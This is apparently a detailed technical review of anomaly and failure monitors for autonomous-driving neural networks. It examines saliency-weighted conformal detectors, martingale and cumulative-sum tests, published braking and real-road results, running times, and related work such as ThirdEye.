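If a saliency map's weights add up to 1 over 50,176 pixels, they average about 0.00002, which leaves the masked image almost black. Deep SVDD networks have no bias terms, so they map a black image to zero and nearly black images to outputs that are close together. An implementation probably has to multiply the maps by a large constant before masking, which preserves the relative weights.

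### From weighted scores to p-values

The rest of the method works the same way with or without saliency. The p-value is still the share of calibration images that score at least as high as the new one, with a small correction. For $n$ calibration images with scores $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$p = \frac{\left|\{\, i : A_i \ge A(x) \,\}\right| + 1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose the frame with the sign has a p-value of about 0.01 without saliency. If half of the calibration images have a weighted score at least as high as the frame's, its p-value with saliency is about 0.5.

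Cai and Koutsoukos leave out of their formula the two added ones, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include to make the guarantee exact and to prevent p-values of zero. The martingale divides by powers of the p-values, so a single zero makes it infinite. By chance alone, about one familiar frame in 2,041 scores higher than every calibration image and would get a p-value of zero. At 20 frames per second, the martingale would become infinite roughly every 100 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos had very few false alarms, so their code presumably replaces zeros with a small positive number.

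### The martingale as a bet

*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, by Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), explains the martingale as a gambling game. A player starts with capital of 1 and bets that p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the capital by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon - 1}$, where $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressive the bet is. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

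For familiar inputs, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is then exactly 1. The game is fair, so large winnings are evidence that the inputs have changed. Ville's inequality makes this precise: if the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the chance that the capital $M_t$ ever reaches $C$ is small,

$$P\big(\text{some } M_t \ge C\big) \le \frac{1}{C}$$

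For example, a detector that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 100 would have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

The best $\epsilon$ depends on how small the p-values turn out to be, which nobody knows in advance. The integral in Cai and Koutsoukos's martingale therefore averages the capital over all values of $\epsilon$, which makes it a "simple mixture" martingale. It becomes easier to interpret when rewritten in terms of $L$, the sum of the logarithms with the sign reversed:

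$$M = \int_0^1 \epsilon^{N} e^{(1-\epsilon)L}\, d\epsilon, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k$$

For a given $N$, the martingale depends only on $L$, and it grows as $L$ grows. Here are some values for ten p-values:

| Ten p-values | $L$ | $M$ | $\ln M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 6.9 | about 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Nine of 0.5, one of 1/2,041 | 13.9 | about 0.85 | −0.2 |
| All 0.05 | 30.0 | about 2,100 | 7.7 |
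| All 0.01 | 46.1 | about 1.8 × 10⁸ | 19.0 |
| All 1/2,041 | 76.2 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ | 43.6 |

One extreme p-value among nine ordinary ones leaves the capital below its starting value of 1, so pooling suppresses isolated extreme values. The last row shows the strongest evidence that ten p-values can provide with 2,040 calibration images, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/2,041. A small calibration set therefore slows detection. With the 127 calibration images that Cai and Koutsoukos used for their steering network, the largest possible $\ln M$ from ten p-values is about 21.

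### The cumulative-sum test for the VAE

The running total in the VAE version is a cumulative-sum test, which adds the logarithm of each frame's martingale $M_t$ and subtracts a constant $\delta$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln M_t - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then resets $S_t$ to zero. Cai and Koutsoukos write the test with $M_t$ but use its logarithm in their experiments, since $M_t$ gets very large. The logarithm also changes how the test behaves, because with $M_t$ itself, a single frame with ten p-values of 0.01 would give a value several hundred thousand times larger than any of their thresholds.

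In one of their settings, $N$ is 10, $\delta$ is 6 and $\tau$ is 156. When all the p-values are 0.5, each frame contributes −1.6 − 6, so the total stays at zero. When they are all 0.01, each frame adds 19.03 − 6 = 13.03. The total reaches 156.3 after 12 frames, so the alarm takes 0.6 seconds. P-values of 0.05 add only 1.66 per frame, so the alarm takes 94 frames, or 4.7 seconds. Ten p-values of 0.07 add nothing. Even with every p-value at 1/2,041, the alarm takes five frames.

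Suppose the sign in the example stays in view for ten frames. Without saliency, the total climbs to 130 and falls back to zero within another 18 frames, with no alarm. At 12 frames, the same detector would raise a false alarm. With saliency, the p-values are about 0.5 and the total stays at zero. The weighting removes disturbances of any length in parts of the image that have little influence on the network's output, whereas the cumulative sum alone tolerates only short ones.

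Cai and Koutsoukos's printed algorithm for the saliency version adds the previous frame's martingale, while their algorithm for the plain VAE adds the current frame's. This delays the saliency version's alarm by one frame. If the code matches the printed algorithms, one frame of any difference in delay between the two versions comes from this detail rather than from the saliency maps.

Cutting the total off at zero solves a problem that Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) describe in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*. On familiar data, the gambler's capital tends to shrink. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and one p-value per frame, it typically falls by 18% per frame and is about $10^{-17}$ after 200 frames. It would then take about 24 frames with p-values of 0.01 to get back to 1. Their version works on logarithms and never lets the total fall below zero, so the detector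 is always ready to respond. They trace this kind of test to Page's 1954 work on industrial quality control. Such tests are optimal when the distributions before and after the change are both known, which is almost never true of camera images.

### The sliding window for deep SVDD

The deep SVDD version raises an alarm as soon as the martingale of the last $N$ frames passes a threshold, without keeping a running total. Cai and Koutsoukos noted in 2020 that a martingale over every frame since the start of the drive would keep growing even on familiar drives, because neighbouring frames are correlated. The window limits how much of this correlation can build up.

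Their two papers justify the window's length differently. In 2020 they wanted a short window so that its frames would differ only by random noise and their order would not matter. In 2022 they measured the correlation of the anomaly scores over time and found that its average fell below 0.1 for time scales longer than 9 frames, so they used a window of 10.

Frames can be dependent even when the average correlation between their scores is low. For example, if neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further frame, the average over gaps of one to ten frames is just under 0.1.

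### Which guarantees are lost

Saliency weighting preserves the p-value's guarantee for a single image drawn independently from the same source as the calibration images, as long as the weights apply to the calibration images too. But a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 2,040 images, the true rate would usually be between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

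The martingale's guarantee requires independent p-values, and neither detector has them. For the VAE, the ten copies all come from the same frame. If the copies were identical, their p-values would be too, so in 1% of familiar frames all ten would be 0.01 or less and the martingale would reach 180 million. With independent p-values, it would reach that value in at most one in 180 million familiar frames. Real copies differ a little from each other, so the actual rate is somewhere between these two.

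In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos argued that the copies are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that their p-values are therefore independent and uniformly distributed. In 2022 they reversed this, pointing out that the copies come from a distribution that depends on the current frame, not from the one that produced the calibration images, so the p-values are neither independent nor uniform. The earlier claim had already spread to *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), which credits the 2020 VAE detector with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

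The p-values are also dependent in a subtler way, because they all use the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every later p-value comes out too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, derived how this affects Fisher's method, a classical way of combining p-values that uses twice the sum $L$ above. For a fixed number of p-values, thresholding the mixture martingale is equivalent to Fisher's test, so their result applies directly.

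They found that when there are three times as many p-values as calibration images, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has a rate of 20.5%. For ten p-values and 2,040 calibration images, their formula gives about 5.04%. Sharing the calibration set is therefore a minor problem for a short window, much smaller than the similarity of neighbouring frames. For a monitor that accumulates evidence over thousands of frames, sharing the set would matter too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs a martingale against one frozen reference set, so it reports its false-alarm rates as measurements, not as a proven bound.

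The cumulative sum also loses the guarantee of Ville's inequality. Volkhonskiy and colleagues say this happens because the total is cut off at zero, and that it happens even with perfectly independent data. Since the total can always start rising again from zero, a false alarm is bound to come eventually on a long enough drive. The values of $\delta$ and $\tau$ therefore can't be read as error rates, and the false-alarm rate can only be found by counting alarms on familiar drives.

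These violations can cause many false alarms in practice. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a simple mixture martingale on the errors of time-series forecasting models, with a threshold that should limit false alarms to 5% of runs. On artificial scores that were independent, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data such as electricity and traffic records, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs, while the 5% limit would allow alarms in about 7.

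Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, but Han and Qu also ran the complete system on artificial streams without any drift and got alarms in all 60 runs. Their forecasting system kept adapting as it ran, and its scores came from that adaptation. The networks in the braking system stay fixed, and their detectors use short windows or a cumulative sum with a large $\delta$, so these detectors should do much better. The experiment still shows that a threshold taken from the theory can fail completely when the theory's assumptions do not hold.

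*CODiT* scores windows of frames instead of single frames to try to keep a guarantee. Kaur and colleagues train a network to recognise how a short clip has been altered, for instance by reversing it or skipping every second frame, and use the network's errors on a new clip as the anomaly score. They apply several randomly chosen alterations to the clip and combine the resulting p-values with Fisher's method. Their proof assumes that these p-values are independent, which is doubtful because they all describe the same clip, as with the VAE's copies.

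Scoring whole clips detects a kind of anomaly that frame-by-frame detectors miss. When a camera gets stuck and keeps sending the same picture, each frame looks normal, and Kaur and colleagues found that the 2020 VAE detector did poorly on such clips. Saliency weighting cannot help, because the saliency map of a normal-looking frame is normal too.

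## Did saliency weighting make detection more reliable in driving tests?

The published driving tests give little sign that saliency weighting made detection more reliable. In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos compared their detectors with and without saliency maps on simulated emergency braking and on real road images from Ford. The detectors with saliency maps raised about as many false alarms as those without, and their correct alarms came later. In another test, painted lines misled a simulated driving network, but there are no separate results for the saliency versions.

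The VAE always used I-GOS maps and deep SVDD always used VisualBackProp maps. Cai and Koutsoukos left out the other two pairings for lack of space. If saliency affects the two detectors differently, the cause could be the map or the detector.

### Braking in rising rain

Each simulated episode began with a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 m behind a stopped car. The braking controller had to stop the moving car 1 to 3 m short of the stopped one, which takes about 7 seconds, or 140 frames. Rain intensity started between 0 and 10 on the simulator's 100-point scale. It began to rise between frames 10 and 30, climbed by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, and levelled off between frames 90 and 110. It stayed within the training limit of 20 in 108 episodes and exceeded that limit in the other 92.

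Cai and Koutsoukos ran each detector at six combinations of settings. The settings control how many p-values the detector pools and how much evidence it needs to raise an alarm. They then chose three more combinations that gave no false alarms and counted the missed detections. They followed a similar procedure on the Ford images. The table shows the total errors over all settings and the average delays.

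| Test | Detector | False alarms, six settings | Missed detections, three further settings | Average delay in frames, six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | VAE | 4 of 648 | 2 of 276 | 18.6 |
| Braking | VAE with I-GOS | 3 of 648 | 3 of 276 | 22.9 |
| Braking | Deep SVDD | 4 of 648 | 1 of 276 | 14.4 |
| Braking | Deep SVDD with VisualBackProp | 5 of 648 | 2 of 276 | 15.4 |
| Ford | VAE | 0 of 300 | 1 of 150 | 11.9 |
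| Ford | VAE with I-GOS | 0 of 300 | 0 of 150 | 14.5 |
| Ford | Deep SVDD | 0 of 300 | 1 of 150 | 11.5 |
| Ford | Deep SVDD with VisualBackProp | 0 of 300 | 0 of 150 | 12.0 |

In the braking test, false alarms across the settings totaled 8 both with and without saliency. These totals overstate the evidence, because every setting ran on the same 108 episodes, so one difficult episode could account for several of the alarms. With saliency, missed detections rose from 3 to 5 in the braking test and fell from 2 to 0 on the Ford images. At the six original settings, no detector missed an anomaly in the braking test, and the only miss on the Ford images came from the VAE without saliency.

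The missed detections depend on the settings as much as on the detectors. With ten copies per frame, the saliency-weighted VAE missed two episodes at one of the three further settings, but had no misses or false alarms at one of the original six. The setting with the two misses subtracts 8 instead of 6 from the running total at each frame, which probably cancelled out the weak evidence from episodes where the rain only just passed 20.

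### Later alarms

The only consistent effect of saliency weighting was slower detection. The saliency version was slower in all 24 pairs of runs with the same settings across both tests. For the VAE with ten copies, the average delay in the braking test rose from 18.65 to 23.36 frames at one setting. The difference is about a quarter of a second, in which a car at the initial speed travels about 6 m. The car has already begun to slow down by then, so the real distance is shorter, but the controller's target gap is only 1 to 3 m. For deep SVDD, the delay rose by about one frame.

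The weighted detector may look slow because of the shared settings. Cai and Koutsoukos tuned them on the detectors without saliency and reused them for the saliency versions, whose scores behave differently. The results for the plain VAE are identical to those in Cai and Koutsoukos's 2020 paper, which did not use saliency. A threshold that suits one detector may be too strict for another.

But the weighted detectors were still slower when each detector got its best setting. Among the original settings with no false alarms, the fastest plain VAE had a delay of 18.46 frames, compared with 22.83 for the fastest weighted one. For deep SVDD, the delays were 13.29 and 14.32 frames. In the three further settings, where Cai and Koutsoukos did adjust the two VAE detectors separately, the weighted version was still almost five frames slower. The one-frame lag in the printed algorithm for the saliency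 version could explain at most one of those frames.

In Cai and Koutsoukos's table, the saliency-weighted VAE's average delay ranged from 21.14 to 24.04 frames (up to 1.2 seconds) across all six settings. This contradicts their statement that the delay was below 20 frames, or one second, for all four detectors.

### Is a later alarm a better one?

They defend the delay by arguing that the alarm should respond to the monitored network's error rather than to the rain itself. When the rain has only just passed 20, the distance estimate is still accurate, so an alarm then serves little purpose. The weighted detector's p-values stay higher at this stage and fall as the rain gets heavier. On this view, part of the delay in the table is correct behaviour, because the change is still harmless.

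The argument is plausible, and the extra rain is small. If the rain rises by 0.3 points per frame, the middle of the range, it reaches about 25.6 after the plain VAE's average delay and 27.0 after the weighted one's. But Cai and Koutsoukos do not report the distance error at each alarm, so we can't tell whether the extra quarter of a second was harmless. In their example episode, the error eventually reached almost 9 m and the car crashed.

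The Ford results also fit this defence poorly. The unfamiliar Ford clips come from a different drive, with different weather and a different type of road, so the change is noticeable from the first frame. The weighted VAE was still 2.6 frames slower on average, or more than a third of a second at the camera's seven frames per second.

A simpler explanation is that the weighting discards evidence. Rain changes the whole picture, including the sky and the roadside, and the plain VAE adds up its reconstruction errors everywhere. The weighted VAE relies mostly on the few regions that influence the distance estimate, so it has less evidence in each frame and needs more frames to detect the rain. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published tables are not enough to tell them apart.

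Small changes are difficult for this type of detector in any case. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that reconstruction error is less reliable for anomalies at the edge of the training distribution, such as a rain level of 21 when the VAE was trained on levels up to 20. They use the VAE's compressed representation of the image instead, and try to identify which feature of the scene, such as rain or brightness, has changed.

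### The traffic sign

The best evidence for saliency weighting comes from a single episode in which the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly. With I-GOS weighting, the sign affected the p-values less, as expected.

The sign did not cause a false alarm even without saliency, because the cumulative sum absorbed the disturbance. The weighting improved the p-values in this episode but did not change the outcome. Plain deep SVDD also reacted less to the sign than the VAE did, and Cai and Koutsoukos list it as an alternative remedy. In the braking test, deep SVDD had about as many false alarms as the weighted VAE (4 against 3), raised its alarms 8.5 frames earlier on average, and ran about fifteen times faster. For this braking system, switching from the VAE to deep SVDD would help far more than adding saliency maps.

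Cai and Koutsoukos also don't say what triggered the eight false alarms that occurred without saliency weighting. If most of them came from signs and similar distractions, saliency weighting should have removed them, but it removed some and added others. With five copies per frame, for instance, the plain VAE had two false alarms at a threshold of 42 and none at 49, while the weighted VAE had one at each threshold.

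Saliency weighting probably had little room to improve reliability because the cumulative sum already kept false alarms low. Cai and Koutsoukos found that the VAE's martingale values for familiar and unfamiliar frames overlapped by around 32%, so a simple threshold on them would produce many false alarms. With the cumulative sum, there were between 0 and 2 false alarms in 108 episodes. A fairer test of saliency would use scenes with many unfamiliar but irrelevant features, such as unusual billboards, roadworks beside the lane or odd buildings, where a detector without saliency weighting often raises false alarms.

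### Painted lines on the road

The driving network in this test comes with CARLA and turns camera images into steering, acceleration and braking commands. Its developers trained it on 14 hours of human driving. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their detectors on only 506 images from drives in two kinds of weather and calibrated them on 127 more. Each of the 105 episodes with painted lines shows a right turn and two black lines, whose positions and angles vary.

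The detectors flagged all 105 attacked episodes, 69 of which ended in a crash, but Cai and Koutsoukos do not say which of the four detectors this covers. They plot one attacked episode in which all four respond strongly, but they give no table comparing the versions with and without saliency. They also do not count false alarms on unpainted roads, and a detector that always raised an alarm would also flag all 105 episodes. The 2020 paper, which predates the saliency maps, has the same two numbers.

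In the other 36 episodes, the lines changed the image without causing a crash. These episodes would have been a good test of saliency weighting, because a weighted detector should not have raised an alarm for any lines that barely influenced the steering. If the 105 detections do include the weighted detectors, the maps didn't suppress any of these alarms. But the lines may have changed the car's path without causing a crash, so the absence of a crash is only a rough sign that they were harmless. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos wrote that distinguishing harmful attacks from harmless ones using only the images was an interesting question for further research. They still had no results on it in 2022, and they left attacks that also target the detector to future work.

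### Real roads

In the Ford test, the monitored network estimates how much the car's heading changes from one frame to the next. Its average error on test images was 0.016 degrees. Cai and Koutsoukos used 3,556 images for training and 889 for calibration, all from one drive by one vehicle in cloudy weather on freeways, overpasses and bridges. They tested on 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar clips of 20 seconds each. The unfamiliar clips come from a drive through residential streets in sunny weather.

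No detector raised a false alarm at any setting. This is reassuring because the images are real rather than simulated, but it means the test cannot show that saliency reduces false alarms. The two drives also differ so much that a detector could succeed just by responding to bright light or houses. All 50 unfamiliar clips come from the same drive, so they are less independent than clips from 50 separate drives would be.

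Saliency weighting did slightly better on missed detections here, with none in the tuned settings compared with two without it. Each miss was one clip out of 50 at a single setting. The network's errors were larger in the unfamiliar example clip than in the familiar one, but Cai and Koutsoukos do not say how large an error would make an alarm necessary.

### How much 108 episodes can show

A detector that raises no false alarms in 108 episodes could still raise them in almost 3% of episodes in the long run. At seven seconds each, the 108 episodes add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. A detector that raised one false alarm per hour, which a driver would find unbearable, would still have about an 81% chance of raising none in that time.

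Comparing two good detectors takes far more data. Suppose saliency weighting cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% of episodes. An experiment would need roughly 2,300 familiar episodes for each detector to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Running both detectors on the same episodes would reduce the number, but probably not to 108. The test therefore cannot rule out that saliency weighting helps, but any benefit was too small for it to detect.

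The tuning makes the absolute error rates look better than they would be on new drives. Cai and Koutsoukos note that one could choose the settings from familiar data alone, but they also used unfamiliar episodes because this improves performance. A developer can do the same only with recordings of the expected anomaly, such as rising rain, whereas detectors are needed mainly for anomalies that nobody foresaw.

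The definition of "out-of-distribution" is another weakness. Cai and Koutsoukos base it on the simulator's settings, so rain of 21 is an anomaly and rain of 19 is not, whatever the distance network does. They acknowledge that some of these changes are too slight to show up in the images. But defining anomalies by rain puts a method designed to ignore changes that don't affect the network at a disadvantage.

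Guérin and colleagues found that the monitor that best recognises out-of-distribution inputs is not necessarily the one that best catches errors. Similarly, the weighted VAE could be slower to recognise rain but better at recognising bad distance estimates. This would be easy to check, because the simulator provides the true distance at every frame. One could measure the delay from the first frame where the estimate is wrong by more than, say, 2 m, and treat any alarm in an episode without such an error as false.

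### Running time

| Component | Median time per frame |
|---|---|
| Distance network in the braking test | 3.9 ms |
| I-GOS map | 4.4 ms |
| VisualBackProp map | 1.4 ms |
| VAE with 5, 10 or 20 copies | 15.5, 31.4 or 64.7 ms |
| VAE with I-GOS, 5, 10 or 20 copies | 20.2, 36.5 or 70.6 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 2.3 to 2.4 ms |
| Deep SVDD with VisualBackProp | 3.5 to 3.7 ms |

The saliency maps added little computing time in these tests. I-GOS added about 5 ms to the VAE, and VisualBackProp added just over 1 ms to deep SVDD. Most of the VAE's time went into generating its copies. Cai and Koutsoukos also timed a simple method that searches all 8,160 training images for the ten most similar to each new frame. It took about two seconds per frame, which is too slow for driving.

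They conclude that the detectors run in much less time than the interval between frames. This is true of deep SVDD but not of the VAE with 20 copies in the braking test, where a frame arrives every 50 ms. The weighted version takes 70.6 ms per frame, so it would fall more than a second behind within 60 frames. A real car can't pause while the detector finishes, as a simulator can. With ten copies, the weighted VAE fits into 50 ms, but the distance network also needs some of that time if both share a processor.

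I-GOS ran surprisingly fast. The original search needs about 260 gradients, yet here the whole map took barely longer than one forward pass of the distance network. Processing many masked images at once would save time, and some of the 3.9 ms is probably fixed overhead, since the similar network for the Ford images ran in 0.5 ms. Even so, Cai and Koutsoukos probably ran a much shorter search than the original, though they do not report the number of rounds. A shorter search would produce a rougher mask, so these results may understate how well a full I-GOS map could work, but a full map might take too long to compute for driving.

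### What other researchers found

No other group appears to have published a replication of the saliency-weighted detectors, but Kaur and colleagues retested the plain VAE detector as a baseline for their own method, CODiT. They trained the VAE detector on simulated drives in clear weather, then used image-editing software to add gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness. Its AUROC was 53.6% for rain, 52.0% for fog, 53.2% for snow and 50.9% for night, all close to chance. CODiT scored between 96.7% and 99.7%.

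Kaur and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and their setup differed from the braking test. They scored windows of 16 frames, and their drives were not repeated approaches to a stopped car. Every episode in the braking test shows much the same scene, so a VAE can learn it closely, and rain stands out. In more varied scenes, ordinary variation may hide the rain. The near-perfect braking results may therefore reflect the simplicity of the scene more than the quality of the detector. Saliency weighting might help in a more varied setting, but Kaur and colleagues did not test it.

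The only direct follow-up comes from the same group. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built the prediction network into the VAE, so that the VAE's compressed representation of an image depends on the predicted class or value. One of their anomaly scores uses layer-wise relevance propagation as the saliency map:

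$$A(x) = \lVert r \odot (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2$$

Here $r$ is the relevance map, again divided by its total. Because the weight is inside the square, a pixel with ten times the relevance of another gets a hundred times the weight, compared with ten times in the earlier score. Regions of low relevance therefore contribute almost nothing to the score. This should suppress distractions such as the traffic sign more strongly, but it also makes the detector more dependent on an accurate map. Cai and colleagues report few false alarms across several kinds of shift, but this result is for the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the relevance weights.

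Later work has tended to judge monitors by how well they predict failures rather than how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used more than 70 simulated drives with over 250 failures, in which a lane-keeping network drove off the road in bad weather or after deliberate damage to the network. Their best monitor was an ensemble of several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random start, which raises an alarm when the copies disagree about the steering angle.

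The ensemble and a related uncertainty method caught 6% to 15% more failures than two existing monitors, one based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the other on attention maps. The attention-map monitor scores the map itself instead of using it to weight pixels, so this comparison doesn't test saliency weighting. It does show that other ways of using the network's internals can compete with saliency maps. Grewal and colleagues also consider heat maps computationally demanding to produce while driving, although VisualBackProp takes only 1.4 ms.

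Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, go further and argue that the field should replace detecting distribution shift with safety monitoring. They also want systems to recover from a shift where possible, whereas most current methods only make the network abstain. If they are right, the rain threshold was the wrong target in the braking test, and the weighted VAE's later alarms count against it only if the distance estimates had already become dangerous.

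Nobody has yet shown that saliency maps add anything to a strong baseline in driving, though researchers have begun to run the kind of controlled comparison that would test this. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors that read the internal signals of two driving networks, one that maps lanes and one that plans the car's path. Simple baselines that used only the vehicle's state and the networks' outputs outperformed the main internal monitors, and adding internal signals to the baselines gave no statistically resolved gain. The audit did not cover saliency maps, which are also signals from inside the monitored network, so its results apply to them only by analogy.

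## Can a monitor look for anomalies in the saliency map itself?

A detector can also take the saliency map as its only input, instead of the camera image. A steering network on a familiar road tends to produce similar maps from one frame to the next, with most of the influence on the lane markings, so an unusual map suggests that something is wrong. Cai and Koutsoukos, by contrast, used maps only to weight an image's reconstruction errors or to mask the image.

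The design works best at exposing faults in the driving network. With unfamiliar weather, it did about as well as an ordinary VAE in one test and much worse in a retest. This is to be expected, because for a fixed network the map depends only on the image and so adds no information to it. The map can still help by leaving out distractions such as clouds, which makes normal driving easier to learn. But if the network is faulty, the maps can look wrong while the images look normal.

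### Telling two roads apart

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, built on a detector that Richter and Roy designed for a model race car. That detector was an autoencoder trained to copy camera images, and its anomaly score was the mean squared error of the copy. Chen and colleagues doubted that it would work on real roads, where many details, such as the shape of clouds or the colour of shop signs, should not affect steering. They therefore computed a steering network's VisualBackProp map for every image and trained a small autoencoder to copy the maps. Its narrowest layer reduces each 9,600-pixel map to 16 numbers.

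They also replaced the squared error with structural similarity, which compares small patches of the original $x$ and the copy $y$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{2\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y} + c_1}{\bar{x}^2 + \bar{y}^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x, y) + c_2}{\mathrm{var}(x) + \mathrm{var}(y) + c_2}$$

The first factor compares the average brightness of the two patches, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, and the second compares their patterns through the variances and the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. A perfect copy scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. For a patch with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a copy that is 0.1 too bright everywhere has a squared error of 0.01 and a similarity of about 0.98. A copy with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 has the same squared error, but its similarity is 0.89. A flat grey copy,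 the extreme case of blur, has a similarity of about 0. The low score for blur matters because autoencoders trained on squared error tend to produce blurry copies even of familiar images.

Chen and colleagues tested 500 familiar images from the Udacity dataset, which has more than 45,000 frames of real driving in California, and 500 unfamiliar images from an indoor track for model cars. The average similarity between a saliency map and its copy was about 0.7 for the Udacity images and almost 0 for the indoor ones, and the detector flagged all 500 indoor images.

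It is unclear how much of this success came from the saliency maps. Chen and colleagues showed results for raw images with squared error, maps with squared error, and maps with structural similarity, and the separation improved at each step. They did not show raw images with structural similarity, which might have worked just as well. The improvement under squared error suggests that the maps helped somewhat, but the results do not show that they are "necessary", as Chen and colleagues concluded.

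In another test, they added random noise to Udacity images. With squared error, the detector could not distinguish noisy images from clean ones, whether it used saliency maps or raw images. With structural similarity on maps it could, though the gap between noisy and clean images was smaller than the gap between the two datasets. The improvement therefore probably came mostly from the new similarity measure, not from the switch to maps.

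An indoor track also differs from a Californian road far more than a wet road differs from a dry one, so the main result is weak evidence about subtler changes. Chen and colleagues did not address whether the steering was wrong on the flagged images.

They did check that the maps depend on what the network has learned. They trained one network on random steering angles and another on real ones, then compared the two maps for the same road image. The map from the network trained on real angles highlighted the edge of the road. This is a single example, but it suggests that maps can reveal a badly trained network. VisualBackProp can do so only for faults in the convolutional layers.

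### Predicting the steering error

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict how wrong the first one would be on each frame. The monitored network was PilotNet, which turns a camera image into a steering-wheel angle, and they had 54,000 frames from one front camera. The second network had the same architecture as PilotNet but took its VisualBackProp maps as input. For comparison, they trained another copy on the camera images. They counted a steering error above five degrees as unsafe and measured the share of unsafe frames that each predictor caught:

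| Steering-wheel angle | Trained on saliency maps | Trained on camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot on gentle bends, where most driving happens, but not at all on sharp turns. PilotNet was weak on sharp turns and at intersections, perhaps because it had no navigation data to show which way the driver meant to go. A predictor can probably learn from the image alone that a sharp turn means a large error, so the map has little to add.

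Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rates, which is a serious gap in the comparison because a predictor that expected a large error on every frame would catch 100% of the unsafe ones. The predictor trained on saliency maps also estimated the size of the error more accurately, so it probably did not just raise more alarms. But it caught only 42% of the unsafe frames on gentle bends.

A good steering network makes too few large errors for a second network to learn from, so Mohseni and colleagues deliberately used a weakly trained PilotNet. They call their results preliminary, and it is an open question whether the method would work for a network good enough to deploy. They also had to copy PilotNet's convolutional layers into the second network before it would learn from the maps, possibly because maps contain less information than images.

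This approach needs recordings in which the correct steering angle is known. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* gives a rough idea of how much such labels help. It compared two monitors that used the same internal features of a lane-mapping network. In detecting large errors, the monitor that only measured how unusual the features were had an AUROC of 0.729, while the one trained on known errors had 0.773.

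### ThirdEye

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built ThirdEye, a monitor that needs no labelled errors. It monitored DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, as the network drove a car around a simulated track at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h). ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame from 20 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad uses the gradient of the steering output, so its maps depend on every layer of the network, including those that VisualBackProp skips.

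In normal driving, the example map has two bright clusters along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, part of the brightness has moved to the background. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways to turn a map into an anomaly score. For a map $h_t$ with $n$ values at frame $t$, they are the average, the change over time and the reconstruction loss:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_{t,i}, \qquad d_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}), \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_{t,i} - \hat{h}_{t,i})^2$$

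In the last formula, $\hat{h}_t$ is the copy made by a VAE trained on maps from normal driving.

The formula for change equals $a_t - a_{t-1}$, the change in the average. If a bright patch jumps from the lane to a tree and keeps its brightness, the average stays the same and the score is zero. Stocco and colleagues describe all their scores as strictly positive, so their code presumably takes absolute values somewhere. The score would respond to the jump if the code takes them pixel by pixel, but not if it takes them after averaging.

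It is also unclear whether the average score rises or falls before a failure. Stocco and colleagues expect maps to become dimmer and more scattered when the network is likely to fail, which would lower the average, yet ThirdEye raises an alarm when a score exceeds its threshold. Either the code reverses the score or, contrary to their explanation, the maps get brighter before a failure.

To reduce the effect of single odd frames, ThirdEye groups frames into windows and takes either the maximum or the mean score in each. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long right tail, to the window scores from normal driving:

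$$p(s) = \frac{s^{\kappa - 1} e^{-s/\theta}}{\Gamma(\kappa)\, \theta^{\kappa}}$$

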